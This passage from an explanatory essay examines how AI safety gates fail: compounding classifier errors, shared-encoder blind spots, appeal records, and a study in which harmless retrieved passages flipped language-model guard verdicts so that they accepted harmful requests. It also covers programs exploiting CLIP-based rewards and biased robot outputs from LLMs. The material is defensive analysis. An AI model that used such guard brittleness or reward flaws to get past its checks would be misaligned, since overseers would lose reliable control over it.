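After five gates, the system has lost about 96 of every 1,000 harmless pictures from the first group and 266 from the second. An auditor who tested each gate separately would find a four-point gap every time and could miss the combined gap of about 17 points.

Five gates that use the same encoder are unlikely to reject pictures independently. In the extreme case, they reject exactly the same pictures, so the overall pass rates stay at 98% and 94%, a gap of only four points. But if the cause is something about a person's face, that person may fail in every service that uses the encoder, even with another photograph.

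Shared errors also reduce protection. If each gate misses 10% of harmful pictures and the errors are independent, five gates together miss one in 100,000, but if all five miss the same pictures, they still miss one in ten. Using different encoders could reduce the overlap, but gates with more independent errors would also reject more harmless pictures between them. Real systems will usually fall between the two extremes, and the only way to find out where is to send the same items through the whole system.

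Accumulated errors also matter when no group is worse off than another. One *Reflex-Guard* classifier has a 5.4% false-positive rate. At that rate, an agent that made 50 harmless requests would have a 94% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. Requests within one task are often alike, so the errors would probably cluster, with some tasks running smoothly and others failing repeatedly.

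### Responsibility, notice and appeal

A gate's decision depends on the supplier who trains the encoder, the toolkit developer who sets the default threshold, and the engineer who installs the component, perhaps without knowing that it has a threshold. Frias found that none of the test suites for the four toolkit components in the audit included a case with two texts that shared their wording but had opposite decisions. Passing those tests could easily have reassured an engineer.

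The company that runs the agent should carry most of the responsibility. It knows what the agent is for and whom its mistakes affect, and it can change the threshold or remove the gate. But it can't examine training data that a supplier keeps secret. Suppliers and toolkit developers should therefore publish error rates for the uses they recommend and not present a default threshold as if it suited every encoder.

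A person can appeal a block only if the company tells them about it and can reconstruct what happened. For each block, the software would need to save the item, the reference point, the score, the threshold and the encoder version. The reviewer must also be able to restore the item and restart any later steps that depended on it. Otherwise, a newspaper's agent might finish an article before anyone restores its blocked photograph.

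Ranking needs a different kind of check because it produces no refusal to report. An operator can plant items that should appear in the results, such as a relevant photograph among many texts, and test whether the agent receives them. Saving the results just below the cut-off would also help investigators see what the agent missed. Notifying everyone whose picture fell just below the cut-off would be impractical, and most of them would have no reason to complain.

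When similarity scores are used as a reward, there is even less to appeal, because the scores have already changed the program's behaviour by the time anyone sees it. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend monitoring such programs independently of the reward. A monitor that used the same CLIP model could approve behaviour that exploited CLIP's mistakes.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest sending cases near the threshold to a person or a slower model. This uses limited time sensibly, but it won't catch confident mistakes. The change from "withhold" to "administer" scored 0.96 against a cut-off of 0.60, so a reviewer who saw only borderline cases would not have seen it. Reviewers also need a random sample of the items that passed easily, and a larger sample where an error could injure someone.

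### Gates that read a written policy

When a language model applies written rules, people can dispute those rules, but the model's verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as safety guards on 6,795 harmful requests, then added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each request, as an agent might after searching for information.

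The added passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and up to 24% for one guard. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, with the guard accepting a harmful request it had previously caught. When the guards judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause much of the instability, and longer reasoning helped only slightly.

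She and her colleagues didn't test similarity gates, whose scores would probably also change if an engineer embedded the request and the passages together. Their results therefore don't show which kind of gate is more stable, but they suggest that a guard meant to judge only the request should receive it separately from the documents.

Using a language model does not remove bias between groups either. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports a test in which models were asked what facial expression a robot should show to people described in various ways. GPT-3.5 chose sadness for blind and Palestinian people, and Mistral 7B chose disgust for Muslim, Jewish and Christian people. Both are old models, but their answers show that a system can treat groups differently without using a similarity score.

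Slower gates make most sense where a mistake is hard to undo. An agent can use similarity to suggest that two documents may be duplicates, then have a language model or a person compare them before it deletes either. It can also search pictures by similarity without deleting the ones it doesn't use. For an instruction about a patient's medicine, a check that processes the whole sentence is worth a quarter-second delay, provided that someone has tested it on pairs such as "withhold" and "administer".
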